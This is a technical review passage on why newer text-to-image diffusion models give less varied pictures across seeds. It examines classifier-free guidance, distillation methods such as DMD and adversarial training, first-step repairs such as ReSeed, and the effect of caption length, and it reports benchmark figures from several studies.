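The appendix doesn't repeat how many pictures version 1.4 made per prompt, but the scores suggest four. The average pairwise similarity for version 1.4 was 0.600, which would give a Vendi score of about 2.6 for sets of four and 4.2 for sets of ten. Average similarity doesn't depend on the size of the set, and it was also much higher for version 3.5, at 0.793.

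Using guidance for only part of the time range worked better than DivIn or CADS alone in both models. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, most of the gain came from switching guidance off for the first and last tenths of the range. Leaving it off for the first 40% raised the Vendi score only slightly more, to 2.02. This fits with what *CAST* found, that the larger version of this model settles an image's layout after about 11% of the process.

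### Whether guidance explains the decline

Recommended guidance scales have mostly fallen since 2022, so stronger guidance is unlikely to explain the decline in variety since then. The usual default for early Stable Diffusion was 7.5, while the sample code on the newer models' cards uses 4.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 3.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 4 for Qwen-Image. Some researchers use higher values, but the 6.25 that Metzer and colleagues used with FLUX.2 klein is still below the old default.

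The card for FLUX.1-dev also uses 3.5, but there the number has a different meaning, because Black Forest Labs trained the model by guidance distillation. In this method, a student network learns to produce in one run what its teacher produces by combining two. The student receives the guidance scale as an extra input, next to the prompt, and training reduces the squared difference between its output and the teacher's guided estimate:

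‖ε_student(zₜ, c, w) − [ε(zₜ, ∅) + w · (ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ, ∅))]‖²

Guidance distillation halves the number of network runs per step, whereas the distillation behind the Turbo models aims to reduce the number of steps. The student's weights contain the effect of guidance, including its effect on variety. In Stable Diffusion, setting the guidance scale to 1 skips a calculation, but in FLUX.1-dev the network has to imitate an unguided teacher, which it can do well only if its training included such low scales. Adamkiewicz and colleagues gave FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 1.5 the same guidance scale, but that setting doesn't work the same way in the two models.

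Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5 make a cleaner comparison, because both use ordinary guidance. In Li, Liu and Kawaguchi's experiments, version 3.5 was much less varied than version 1.4, despite a slightly lower guidance scale (7.0 rather than 7.5). The most varied setting they report for version 3.5 combines two remedies, CADS and DivIn. It reached a Vendi score of 2.10, compared with 2.51 for unmodified version 1.4, and followed prompts less well than version 3.5 normally does. Astolfi and colleagues had also found early versions more varied, after trying a wide range of guidance scales for each model.

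So a higher setting can't be the main cause, but guidance may still account for much of the loss, because it exaggerates existing differences between models. Suppose a newer model gives the four compositions probabilities of 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%, instead of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Before guidance, the effective number of compositions is 3.0 for the newer model and 3.6 for the older one, a difference a user might hardly notice. At a scale of 3, the tilted density reduces these to 1.5 and 2.4. The newer model at 3 then has about as little variety as the older one at 7.5.

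Running early and newer models at a guidance scale of 1 would show how much of the difference in variety exists without guidance. The comparison would be imperfect because unguided pictures from early models are often incoherent, and their faults raise the measured variety.

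## Fast versions of Stable Diffusion XL and 3: what distillation does to variety

A few-step model usually gives less varied pictures than the slower model it was distilled from, even when both have the same architecture. Developers normally start the few-step model from a copy of the slower model's weights, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of distillation.

Distillation makes SDXL much faster. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) timed SDXL at 9.22 seconds per picture with 50 steps, and a distilled four-step version at 0.64 seconds.

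### Adversarial distillation and distribution matching

A student could be trained to produce the same picture as the teacher from the same noise. LCM-SDXL, a student of SDXL, comes close to this. It is trained to predict the same end point from different points on one of the teacher's denoising paths. Such methods tie each seed to a particular picture, but quality often suffers when the student uses very few steps.

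SDXL-Turbo uses adversarial distillation instead. This method trains the student against a GAN-style discriminator, while the teacher's predictions provide a second training signal. In a common form of the adversarial loss, a picture x costs the student

−ln D(x)

where D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real. A picture rated 90% likely to be real costs 0.11, and one rated 50% costs 0.69. Because the loss scores each picture separately, four copies of one convincing dog cost no more than four different convincing dogs. As with GANs, the discriminator can counter such repetition but doesn't guarantee full variety.

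Distribution matching distillation (DMD) compares the student's whole range of pictures with the teacher's. Each training update works as follows:

1. The student turns random noise into a picture.
2. The program adds fresh noise to that picture.
3. The teacher estimates the direction in which the noisy picture would become more typical of the teacher's output. This direction is called the score.
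4. An auxiliary network, which trains continually on the student's pictures, estimates the same thing for the student's output.
5. The program changes the student's weights so that its picture moves along the difference between the two, s_teacher − s_student.

Training thus pushes the student towards pictures it produces less often than the teacher does, and away from those it produces more often. Neither DMD nor the adversarial loss requires a particular seed to give a particular picture.

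### Why reverse KL divergence forgives missing modes

If both score estimates are exact, the DMD update lowers the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the student's distribution q and the teacher's distribution p:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · ln(q(x) / p(x))

This is an average over the student's pictures. It rises sharply when the student often makes a picture that the teacher rarely makes, but a picture that the student never makes has q(x) = 0 and adds nothing, however often the teacher makes it.

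Suppose that 60% of a teacher's dog pictures show the dog from the front and 40% from the side, with nothing in between. These two groups are the teacher's modes. Suppose the student can draw only one view, but draws it exactly as the teacher does. If it draws front views, q(x) is p(x)/0.6 for every picture it makes, so the divergence is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51. If it draws side views, the divergence is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. Training therefore favours the front view. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove the general case in *CoDMD*. If a student is confined to one of several separate modes, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that mode's share, so it is lowest for the largest mode.

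Forward KL divergence, D(p‖q), averages ln(p(x)/q(x)) over the teacher's pictures instead. The student can't produce 40% of those pictures, so the ratio is infinite for each of that 40%, which makes the average infinite. The table shows both divergences as side views become rarer in the student's output.

| Side views in the student's output | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0 |
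| 10% | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| None | 0.51 | Infinite |

A student that drew both views in the right proportions would have a reverse KL of zero, the lowest possible value, so minimizing reverse KL does not in itself make a student narrow. The penalty for dropping a mode is small only when the student can't match the teacher completely. Zhang and colleagues argue that having only a few steps limits a student in this way.

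DMD2, a later version of the method, adds a discriminator to counter the loss of modes in the student's output, although adversarial training is also a suspected cause of SDXL-Turbo's lack of variety. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) notes that the discriminator makes training less stable.

### Three losses with the same teacher

In *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the loss or the small number of steps causes the narrowing. They distilled FLUX.1-dev into four-step students with the same architecture, training pictures and resolution, and changed only the loss. One student used DMD2, another used the adversarial loss behind SDXL-Turbo, and a third used MeanFlow, which trains the student to reproduce the teacher's average direction of travel over a stretch of its path, without a discriminator or distribution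 matching.

Variety within each prompt, measured with CLIP features, stayed nearly constant for the MeanFlow student but shrank sharply during training for the DMD2 student. The adversarial student's variety stayed fairly stable but well below the teacher's. All three students took four steps, so a small number of steps doesn't by itself make pictures similar. However, the experiment can't separate the effects of reverse KL and adversarial training, because DMD2 uses both.

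Guidance worsened the loss of variety but did not fully explain it. With DMD2, variety fell during training even at a guidance scale of 1, and late in training the student's results declined more steeply at higher scales.

Wang and colleagues also compared five published students with their teachers by counting successes over many attempts. If a model follows a prompt correctly with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

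1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

A model that always succeeds on half its prompts and never on the rest has an average success rate of 50%, however many pictures a user generates. A model that succeeds 30% of the time on every prompt does worse with one picture per prompt, but after eight tries it has succeeded at least once on about 94% of prompts. A model with little variety can therefore score higher on a benchmark that generates only one picture per prompt.

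On four benchmarks, with 256 pictures per prompt, every student did better than its teacher on a single try. In 16 of the 20 comparisons, the teacher caught up or moved ahead as the number of tries grew. The four exceptions all involved LCM-SDXL, the student trained to follow its teacher's path. The other students were distilled from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Sana, Qwen-Image and Z-Image.

Success over many tries measures variety only indirectly, since a model could fail on a prompt in many different ways. Wang and colleagues therefore also chose three prompts that both Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its Turbo student always followed correctly, and made 100 pictures for each. The average CLIP distance between two pictures was 2.5 to 3.4 times as large for the teacher as for the student, and this difference can't come from failures to follow the prompt.

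### The student's first step

Gandikota and Bau looked for the point in the process where variety disappears. As *CAST* later did, they calculated the finished picture implied by the network's noise estimate ε̂ at each step:

ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ

The decoder then turns ẑ₀ into a preview. In one SDXL run with a prompt for a dog and a cat on a sofa, a cat's face appeared in a preview partway through, but the finished picture contained only the dog.

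Across 10,000 COCO captions, the students' previews had much of their final structure after one step, while SDXL needed about 30% of its steps to reach the same point, as measured by the DreamSim distance between each preview and the finished picture. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because one step is a quarter of the students' four-step process. But the students have to produce the layout in a single run of the network rather than gradually.

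To test whether the first step causes the loss of variety, Gandikota and Bau used SDXL for that step and the student model for the rest. They made 100 pictures for each of five prompts and calculated the average DreamSim distance between pairs, where a higher figure means more variety.

| Prompt | Distilled student | SDXL for the first step only | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset beach | 0.271 | 0.373 | 0.396 |
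| Cute puppy | 0.199 | 0.265 | 0.233 |
| Futuristic city | 0.198 | 0.283 | 0.237 |
| Person | 0.347 | 0.461 | 0.484 |
| Van Gogh art | 0.305 | 0.366 | 0.337 |
| Average | 0.264 | 0.350 | 0.337 |

The hybrid produced more varied images than the student on all five prompts and more varied images than SDXL on three, though five prompts are too few to establish that it is generally more varied than SDXL. Replacing one student step with one SDXL step gave the best balance of variety and speed, since using more SDXL steps took longer and added little variety.

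A larger test used 30,000 COCO captions and a DMD student of SDXL. The FID (lower is better) was 12.74 for SDXL, 15.52 for the student and 10.79 for the hybrid. The hybrid also had the best CLIP score for prompt following, with 32.12 against 31.83 for SDXL and 31.69 for the student. Its extra variety is therefore unlikely to come mostly from faulty images. The hybrid took as long to run as the student, but it needs both models in memory.

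The student's first step evidently restricts variety, since leaving it out altogether also gave more varied pictures. With only the remaining three steps, the FID fell to 10.12, slightly better than the hybrid's, but the CLIP score dropped to 31.71, and fine details and coherence got worse.

### What the student can still draw

A student might lack variety because distillation has erased much of what its teacher could generate. Gandikota and Bau tested this with small add-ons that each change one attribute or style. They trained them on SDXL, then attached them to four of its students without further training. The table gives the percentage change in CLIP score for the intended attribute.

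| Add-on | SDXL | Turbo | Lightning | LCM | DMD2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 20.4 | 19.0 | 24.8 | 27.1 | 17.8 |
| Smile | 19.7 | 33.5 | 14.0 | 19.5 | 21.4 |
| Muscular | 34.6 | 39.0 | 33.2 | 33.8 | 26.7 |
| Lego | 32.2 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 26.0 | 26.8 |
| Watercolour style | 34.3 | 27.5 | 39.2 | 29.6 | 31.4 |
| Crayon style | 32.7 | 29.5 | 32.5 | 24.7 | 27.8 |

Most of the add-ons worked about as well on the students as on SDXL. Add-ons trained on a student also worked on SDXL, although the researchers had trouble training any on LCM. The students evidently still represent these concepts much as SDXL does. This doesn't prove that the students retain all of SDXL's variety, because an add-on supplies information of its own.

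Harrington and colleagues provided stronger evidence by changing only the initial noise in SDXL-Turbo. In *TWIST*, Baghayi-Nejad, Kim and Ye (2026) similarly got varied poses and scenes from unmodified distilled versions of SDXL by first passing the noise through a small trained network.

### Repairing the first step with a few biases

SDXL is a U-Net, so the results of Gandikota and Bau might not apply to newer transformer models. Tang, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and a four-step DMD student in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026). The teacher normally takes 28 steps. In the hybrid, seven teacher steps replaced the student's first step, and the unchanged student then took its last three.

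The researchers made ten pictures for each of 100 prompts. They measured variety as one minus the average pairwise similarity, computed with features from DINOv3, a newer version of DINO.

| Method | Variety |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.269 |
| Student | 0.214 |
| Teacher for the first interval, then student | 0.312 |
| Student with ReSeed | 0.294 |

The hybrid was more varied than the student on 98 of the 100 prompts. Also replacing the student's later steps with the teacher's added little, because the first interval accounted for 91% of the possible gain. This fits the finding in *CAST* that the layout settles early. The student's first step covers a quarter of the teacher's steps, so it has to fix most of the layout at once.

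ReSeed, the researchers' own method, repairs the student without running the teacher at generation time. It adds a short list of constants, called biases, to the output of each block of the network, but only in the first step. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, it adds 72,192 constants in total, about 0.004% of the student's parameters. The original weights are unchanged.

To train the biases, the researchers ran the teacher from noise z to the latent z₁ that it reaches at the end of the first interval. The teacher's average direction of travel is

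v̄ = (z₁ − z) / (t₁ − t₀)

where t₀ and t₁ mark the start and end of the interval. Training reduces the squared difference between v̄ and the direction that the student predicts from the same noise. If the student reached the teacher's latent for every seed, it would also reproduce all the differences between seeds. The main run used only 7,600 pairs of prompts and noise arrays.

The biases are the same for every prompt and seed, so they can't contain a separate layout for each one. They change how the rest of the network responds to the noise it receives. Their exact values matter. A set of random biases gave a variety of only 0.219, and reversing the sign of the trained biases gave only 0.182.

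The repair slightly reduced quality by most measures. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the CLIP score, which measures prompt following, fell from 0.344 to 0.340, and scores from two models of human preference, PickScore and HPS, fell by 0.7% and 1.5%. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, variety rose from 0.236 to 0.328, while the two preference scores fell by 1.5% and 2.8%. FID improved in both versions of Stable Diffusion. Tang and colleagues found that strengthening the biases by half raised variety in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium even more, to 0.319, but reduced prompt following and preference scores further.

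ReSeed raised the variety of a four-step model distilled from FLUX.1-dev from 0.158 to 0.234, close to FLUX.1-dev's own 0.242. Prompt following improved a little this time, and preference scores dropped only slightly. ReSeed adds less than half a percent to the time per picture.

### Why a hybrid can exceed its teacher

On average, both hybrids gave more varied pictures than their teachers did. The teacher's score is for pictures that went through all its steps, with guidance acting on many of them. In the hybrid, the teacher stops early and the student finishes the picture in three steps, without the usual guidance calculation. If the teacher's later steps pull different layouts towards a few common compositions, stopping it early preserves more of their differences. The student's weights also contain some of the effect of guidance, but most of the layout is already in place by its second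 step.

Some measurements support this. In the SDXL hybrid, variety was highest when the base model's guidance scale was around zero for the first step. Tang and colleagues trained ReSeed with different levels of teacher guidance, and variety fell from 0.313 at a scale of 1 to 0.287 at 10. Even 0.287 is higher than the full teacher's 0.269 at a scale of 7. So weaker guidance in the first interval can't be the whole explanation, and the remaining steps must also matter.

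Errors may also contribute to the variety. A student that starts its second step from the teacher's latent receives an input that was not part of its training, and any resulting faults count as variety. With ReSeed, the Stable Diffusion 3 student's images were more varied than its teacher's but had a lower CLIP score (0.340 against 0.353). The SDXL hybrid had better CLIP and FID scores than its teacher, so errors are a less likely explanation there. Neither study measured how much each factor contributes.

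### Keeping variety during distillation

ReSeed and the hybrids repair a finished student. Diversity-preserved DMD (DP-DMD), which Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis*, changes the distillation itself. It trains the student's first step to head for the latent that the teacher reaches after five of its own steps from the same noise. The DMD loss trains only the later steps. The total loss is

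L = L_DMD + λ · L_first

where L_first is the squared error of the first step's direction and λ is 0.05. The program also blocks the DMD loss from changing the first step. Without this block, preference scores rose quickly early in training while variety fell, which suggests that the DMD loss was undoing what the first step had learned.

Wu and colleagues compared DP-DMD with ordinary DMD and with two common remedies, adding a perceptual loss based on LPIPS and adding a discriminator. All the students of a given teacher had the same training data, budget and guidance. The table shows variety, measured with DINOv3 features, and preference scores from ImageReward.

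| Model | SDXL: variety | SDXL: ImageReward | SD 3.5 Medium: variety | SD 3.5 Medium: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.219 | 1.016 | 0.240 | 1.007 |
| DMD | 0.109 | 0.951 | 0.137 | 1.189 |
| DMD with LPIPS | 0.136 | 0.883 | 0.169 | 1.063 |
| DMD with a discriminator | 0.126 | 1.036 | 0.183 | 1.033 |
| DP-DMD | 0.173 | 1.011 | 0.179 | 1.142 |

Ordinary DMD cut the variety of SDXL by half and that of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by more than 40%. DP-DMD recovered about 60% of the loss in SDXL and 40% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The discriminator recovered slightly more in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but its preference score was much lower and the sample pictures had visible faults. DP-DMD scored 0.65 on GenEval, which tests prompt following, and its teacher scored 0.66.

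Variety is lower if the target for the distilled model's first step comes too early in the teacher's process. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using the latent after the teacher's first step as the target gave a variety score of only 0.157, because that latent is still close to pure noise. Using the tenth step gave 0.187, slightly more than the fifth, but with lower scores for picture quality.

Geometry-aware distillation (GAD), from Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Initial Noise Sensitivity in Text-to-Image Distillation via Geometric Alignment*, trains on small changes to the noise. It adds a term to an existing distillation loss:

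‖[S(z + hv) − S(z)] − [T(z + hv) − T(z)]‖²

S and T are the student's and teacher's outputs, v is a random direction, and h is a small number. The term is zero when a small change in the noise changes both outputs in the same way. Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary distillation matches outputs one at a time, which makes the student's output less sensitive to changes in the noise.

Their direct measurements on PixArt-α give this explanation little support. Before GAD, the student's response to small changes was already 0.98 times as strong as the teacher's, so distillation had hardly weakened it. But the direction of the response was almost unrelated to the teacher's, with a cosine similarity of 0.012, where 1 would be a perfect match. GAD raised that only to 0.014, so even with GAD the student is far from copying the teacher's response to small changes.

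Tang and colleagues trained their own GAD and DP-DMD students of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and compared them with ReSeed. GAD's variety score comes from a single training run, while the other students' results are averages of three runs.

| Method | Variety | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.269 | 0.353 | 32.2 |
| DMD | 0.214 | 0.344 | 37.4 |
| GAD | 0.232 | 0.340 | 35.8 |
| DP-DMD | 0.282 | 0.328 | 43.3 |
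| DMD with ReSeed | 0.294 | 0.340 | 33.5 |

GAD helped least. DP-DMD restored variety but followed prompts noticeably less well, and its pictures as a set were less like real photographs. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, though, DP-DMD and ReSeed were nearly equal, with variety scores of 0.325 and 0.328 and FIDs of 29.1 and 29.3. DP-DMD's poor quality on the older model may therefore depend on how it was trained there. The two approaches can also be combined. Adding ReSeed to the GAD student raised its variety from 0.232 to 0.303, but again somewhat lowered its prompt-following and preference scores.

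*1.x-Distill* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the loss of variety to guidance. DMD normally computes the teacher's score with strong guidance at every noise level, so the student learns from a target that already favours a few compositions. *1.x-Distill* turns teacher guidance off at the highest noise levels, where the layout forms, and keeps it on at the rest. This applies the idea of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues to training instead of generation.

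Over 1,000 COCO captions with four seeds each, the average LPIPS distance was 0.659 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 0.643 for the *1.x-Distill* student. Two other few-step students, Flash and TDM, scored 0.616 and 0.630. The *1.x-Distill* student uses the equivalent of 1.75 full network runs per picture, compared with four for Flash and TDM. These figures don't isolate the effect of guidance, because the students also differ in other ways. The evidence for guidance alone is a set of sample pictures, which show more varied layouts when guidance is off at high noise. Turning it off over too wide a range made quality clearly worse.

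Guidance and reverse KL may both be responsible for the loss of variety. The slow teachers in these tests also use guidance, so a student that copied its teacher perfectly would be just as varied. Guidance can therefore make the student less varied than its teacher only if distillation amplifies the effect of guidance.

### Similar pictures without distillation

Distillation can't explain why newer undistilled models also give similar pictures. Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 Medium are less varied than the early versions, and in *T-DIG* the full Qwen-Image model scored slightly lower than the distilled FLUX.2 klein.

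Guidance can also produce the pattern that Wang and colleagues found in distilled models. They ran the undistilled Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large at guidance scales of 1, 3.5 and 7. A scale of 7 gave the best result for a single picture, but 3.5 did better after a few tries, and with enough tries even 1 did better than 7. Strong guidance made the model more reliable on some prompts but left more prompts without a single success in 256 pictures.

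Distillation usually makes a fast model's pictures less varied than its teacher's. But a student of Qwen-Image would give similar pictures from different seeds even if it copied its teacher perfectly.

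## Stable Diffusion 3.5: variation kept on purpose, and the role of captions

Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*, the October 2024 release note for versions 3.5 Large, Large Turbo and Medium, told users to expect more variation between seeds and described this as intentional. The company said the variation helps to preserve a broad range of knowledge and styles in the base models, which other people can then fine-tune for their own purposes. It also acknowledged that vague prompts may give less predictable results and that the pictures may be uneven in aesthetic quality. The release note contains no measurements of variety and does not specify which older or rival model the new ones are being compared with.

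Hanno Basse, Stability AI's chief technology officer, said in TechCrunch's *Stability claims its newest Stable Diffusion models generate more ‘diverse’ images* that the developers gave each training picture several captions and prioritised the shorter ones. He said this links any given description to a broader range of pictures. This is plausible, because a paragraph about one beagle on one beach fits a single picture, while "a dog" fits thousands. A model often trained on the short caption can learn to associate it with many different scenes.

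### When less variation is no defect

A model that follows prompts better should produce less varied pictures when the prompt is more detailed. Suppose "a dog" allows four breeds, four settings and four camera angles, all equally likely. That makes 64 possible pictures, and choosing one takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. "A beagle on a beach" fixes the breed and the setting, which accounts for 4 bits. Only the camera angle still depends on the seed, so changing the seed should add just 2 bits of variety.

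In general,

H(X) = I(X; C) + H(X | C)

where H(X) is the total variety of a model's pictures over all prompts, I(X; C) is the part that the text determines, and H(X | C) is the part left to the seed. If the total stays the same, better prompt following must reduce the seed's share. A model that ignored the word "beagle" would draw all four breeds on the beach and score 4 bits instead of 2, but the extra variety would consist of mistakes. On this view, newer models have moved choice from the seed to the text, where users can control it.

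Some measurements fit this account. *DIMCIM* found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev produced a less even mix of attributes than Stable Diffusion 2.1 when the prompt didn't specify them. When the prompt did specify an attribute, the two larger models were more likely to show it. *GRADE* (2024), a comparison of 12 models, also links better prompt following with less variety.

However, the argument justifies low variation only in details that the prompt specifies. "A dog" specifies no breed, setting or angle, so a model that followed it perfectly could still leave all 6 bits to the seed. Suppose the model draws one breed 85% of the time and each of the other three 5% of the time. Breed then contributes about 0.85 bits instead of 2. With the same bias in setting and angle, the total is about 2.5 bits, equivalent to about six equally likely pictures instead of 64. Every picture still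 shows a dog, so a test of prompt following would not detect the lost variety.

Long prompts can also suppress more variety than their wording requires. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts of 250 to 450 words with only their first sentence and only their first three sentences. In all four models tested, the Vendi score for six seeds fell as the prompt grew. Backgrounds and hairstyles became more alike even where the text did not mention them. Ordinary seeds evidently miss some of the variety that detailed prompts allow. Li and colleagues' DivIn, which adjusts the initial noise, made pictures more varied at every prompt length from about 20 to more than 500 characters, without lowering the CLIP score.

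Moving choice into the prompt also helps only if users write varied prompts. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, analysed nearly six million prompts from CivitAI, a site where people share pictures and fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion. By their monthly counts, exact repeats rose from 40% of prompts in October 2023 to 55% in April 2024. Prompts with similar wording also tended to give similar pictures. People who reuse a prompt can change the result only by changing the seed, model or settings.

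### Long captions and short prompts

Early Stable Diffusion learned from pictures with their original web captions, which are mostly short and often wrong. *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* (Brack, Katakol and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a picture of a woman with a sword, captioned with a headline about delayed film releases. OpenAI's 2023 paper on DALL-E 3, *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, argued for replacing such text with long descriptions written by a captioning model. This became standard practice, and Stable Diffusion adopted machine-written captions with version 3.

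Long captions might reduce variety by making short prompts unlike the training data. If most captions are paragraphs that describe the dog's breed and collar, the lawn and the light, the model has few examples of "a dog" alone, so it might fill in whatever the prompt leaves out with generic details.

Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, showed that the length of training captions strongly affects how well a model handles short prompts. They trained copies of a model on the same pictures with different mixtures of long and short captions. They then tested each copy on GenEval's short prompts and on two longer versions of them, one that repeated each prompt 12 times and one in which a language model expanded each prompt into a paragraph.

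| Long captions in training | Original prompts | Repeated 12 times | Expanded into a paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

A model trained only on long captions scored 0.17 on the original GenEval prompts. Repeating the text of each prompt raised the score to 0.49 without adding any information, which means prompt length was a large part of the problem. But GenEval measures prompt following, so these results can't show whether the pictures also became more alike.

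Zhang and colleagues used the Vendi score to measure variety in a toy model. Their training data had four clusters of points representing white cats, black cats, white dogs and black dogs. They trained a small diffusion model with these two-word labels and prompted it with "cat" alone. The real cat points had a Vendi score of 1.82. The model's cat points scored 1.43 without guidance and only 1.03 at a guidance scale of 3, which means almost no variety.

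The mathematics suggests a reason. If half of all cats are white and half black, the correct score for "cat" (the direction towards more typical cats) is

s(x | cat) = w · s(x | white cat) + (1 − w) · s(x | black cat)

where w = p(x | white cat) / (p(x | white cat) + p(x | black cat)). Near the white cluster w is almost 1, so the sampler should head for a white cat. But a diffusion model learns the scores, not the probabilities that determine w. If it weights both scores equally everywhere, they lead to the midpoint between the clusters, where the training data has almost no cats.

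The opposite task was easier. A second model, trained only with single-word labels, gave reasonable results for "black dog". Its Vendi score was 1.33 at a guidance scale of 3, compared with 1.10 for the real data. Real captions are less tidy than these labels, and developers often include some short ones, so the toy model shows only that such a loss is possible.

### A direct test of caption length

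Brack and colleagues tested the hypothesis by continuing to train Stable Diffusion 1.1 on one million pictures. Each version was trained on the same pictures in the same order, and only the captions differed. One version used the original web captions, and others used dense descriptions from three captioning models. The researchers then made ten pictures for each of more than 1,000 prompts and measured variety as the average LPIPS distance between pictures from the same very short prompt.

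The version trained on the most detailed captions gave clearly less varied pictures than the version trained on web captions. Its pictures for "fog rolling into New York City", for example, were much more alike. It also tended to use plain grey backgrounds when the prompt didn't mention a background. This is direct evidence that training on long captions can reduce variety between seeds for short prompts.

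The researchers' chart of LPIPS differences covers a range of only about 0.05, though they call the difference drastic. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and its few-step student Flash differed by 0.043 in the *1.x-Distill* tests. Caption length could therefore affect variety about as much as some forms of distillation, though the two experiments used different models and prompts.

Brack and colleagues also tried captions of several fixed lengths, and captions with a random length for each picture. Random lengths reduced the loss of variety and gave the best prompt following overall. This supports the general idea behind Stability AI's mixture of captions, but it doesn't test the company's recipe or its preference for short captions. Making the captioning model's word choice more random also helped slightly. Having it write as different characters, such as a photographer or a biologist, made prompt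 following much worse.

Other developers have used or suggested similar mixtures. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023), an early study of machine-written captions, suggested trying several shorter captions for each picture instead of one long one. *Edify Image* (2024) describes models trained on both original captions and long machine-written ones so that they could handle short and long prompts. In *EvalGIM* (Hall, Mañas and colleagues, 2024), models trained on both kinds of caption had higher coverage than models trained on one kind. Using only machine-written captions was particularly harmful when the prompts were object names. However, coverage is measured over a whole set of pictures, so this is only indirect evidence about variety between seeds.

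Short captions can also reduce the variety of a model's pictures. *GRADE* proposes that one cause of low variety is captions that leave out details. If people mention a dog's breed mainly when it is unusual, pictures captioned just "a dog" will mostly show common breeds, and the model will learn to draw those breeds by default. Mixing short and long captions doesn't remove this bias from the training data.

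The evidence that long captions reduce variety comes from a small experiment on an early model. Brack and colleagues expect the result to hold for models of other sizes and designs but did not test any. Nobody has shown how much of the sameness in a large recent model comes from its captions, because that would require retraining the model with different captions.

### What prompt rewriting restores

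Many systems use a language model to expand short prompts into text like the image model's training captions. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, this raised the GenEval score of the model trained only on long captions from 0.17 to 0.73, higher than any score for the model trained only on short captions. The researchers therefore recommend training on long captions and rewriting the prompts.

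Whether rewriting also restores variety depends on how often the language model rewrites the prompt. If it turns "a dog" into "a beagle on a beach" once and the image model uses that text with every seed, every picture will show a beagle on a beach, which leaves at most 2 bits of variety in the example with 64 pictures. If the language model writes a new version for each picture, choosing evenly among the breeds and settings, the text supplies 4 bits and the seed can supply the other 2.

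Zhang and colleagues used the second method, with a different expansion of up to 30 words for every picture. The resulting sets of pictures were more varied and more attractive than those made from the original prompts. For the shortest prompts, they could be more varied than matching real photographs. But the pictures followed the original prompts less well, and more of them fell outside the range of real photographs. The breeds and settings now came from the language model, and they don't necessarily appear as often as they do in the world.

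Expansion works badly when the prompt is already long. When Ruan and colleagues tried it on their 250- to 450-word prompts, the Vendi score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large rose from 2.14 to 3.17. But its prompt-following score fell from 76 to 38 out of 100, which means that much of the added variety came from images straying from the prompt.

The PromptMoG method changes the encoded prompt instead of its words. It places about 50 points at an equal distance from the original encoding, picks one at random for each picture and adds a little noise. The points are close enough to the original to keep most of its meaning. In Qwen-Image, this raised the Vendi score from 1.73 to 1.88 and lowered the prompt-following score only from 87 to 85. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the Vendi score rose only from 2.14 to 2.20. These gains are small, but the 15 participants in a study judged the new sets more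 varied than the originals in over 80% of comparisons.

### Whether Stable Diffusion 3.5 kept its promise

Stable Diffusion 3.5 varies more between seeds than several other recent models, but less than the early versions of Stable Diffusion. The unmodified models in Ruan and colleagues' tests give the clearest comparison with recent models. The researchers made six pictures for each of 1,000 long prompts at default settings. FLUX.1-Krea-dev is a variant of FLUX.1, and CogView4 is another open model.

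| Model | Vendi score, Inception features | Vendi score, DINOv3 features | Prompt following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.14 | 1.92 | 76.2 |
| CogView4 | 1.93 | 1.50 | 80.4 |
| FLUX.1-Krea-dev | 1.92 | 1.71 | 83.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 1.73 | 1.32 | 86.6 |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced the most varied images when measured with either kind of feature, but it also followed the prompts least well, so part of its lead may come from mistakes. The long prompts are also a poor test of the company's statement, which is mainly about vague prompts. In *T-DIG*, however, both tested sizes of version 3.5 were again more varied than Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 klein.

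There is little evidence that Stable Diffusion 3.5 produces more varied pictures than Stable Diffusion 3. In *GeoDiv*, which used short prompts, its pictures were slightly less varied. In the classifier tests with category names, neither Medium nor Large produced better training pictures than Stable Diffusion 3, and Large did much worse than Medium, possibly because its pictures were less varied.

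Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large was less varied than version 2.1 in *DIMCIM*, and Medium was less varied than version 1.4 in the DivIn experiments. Short captions may have helped, but they did not restore the variety of the 2022 versions.

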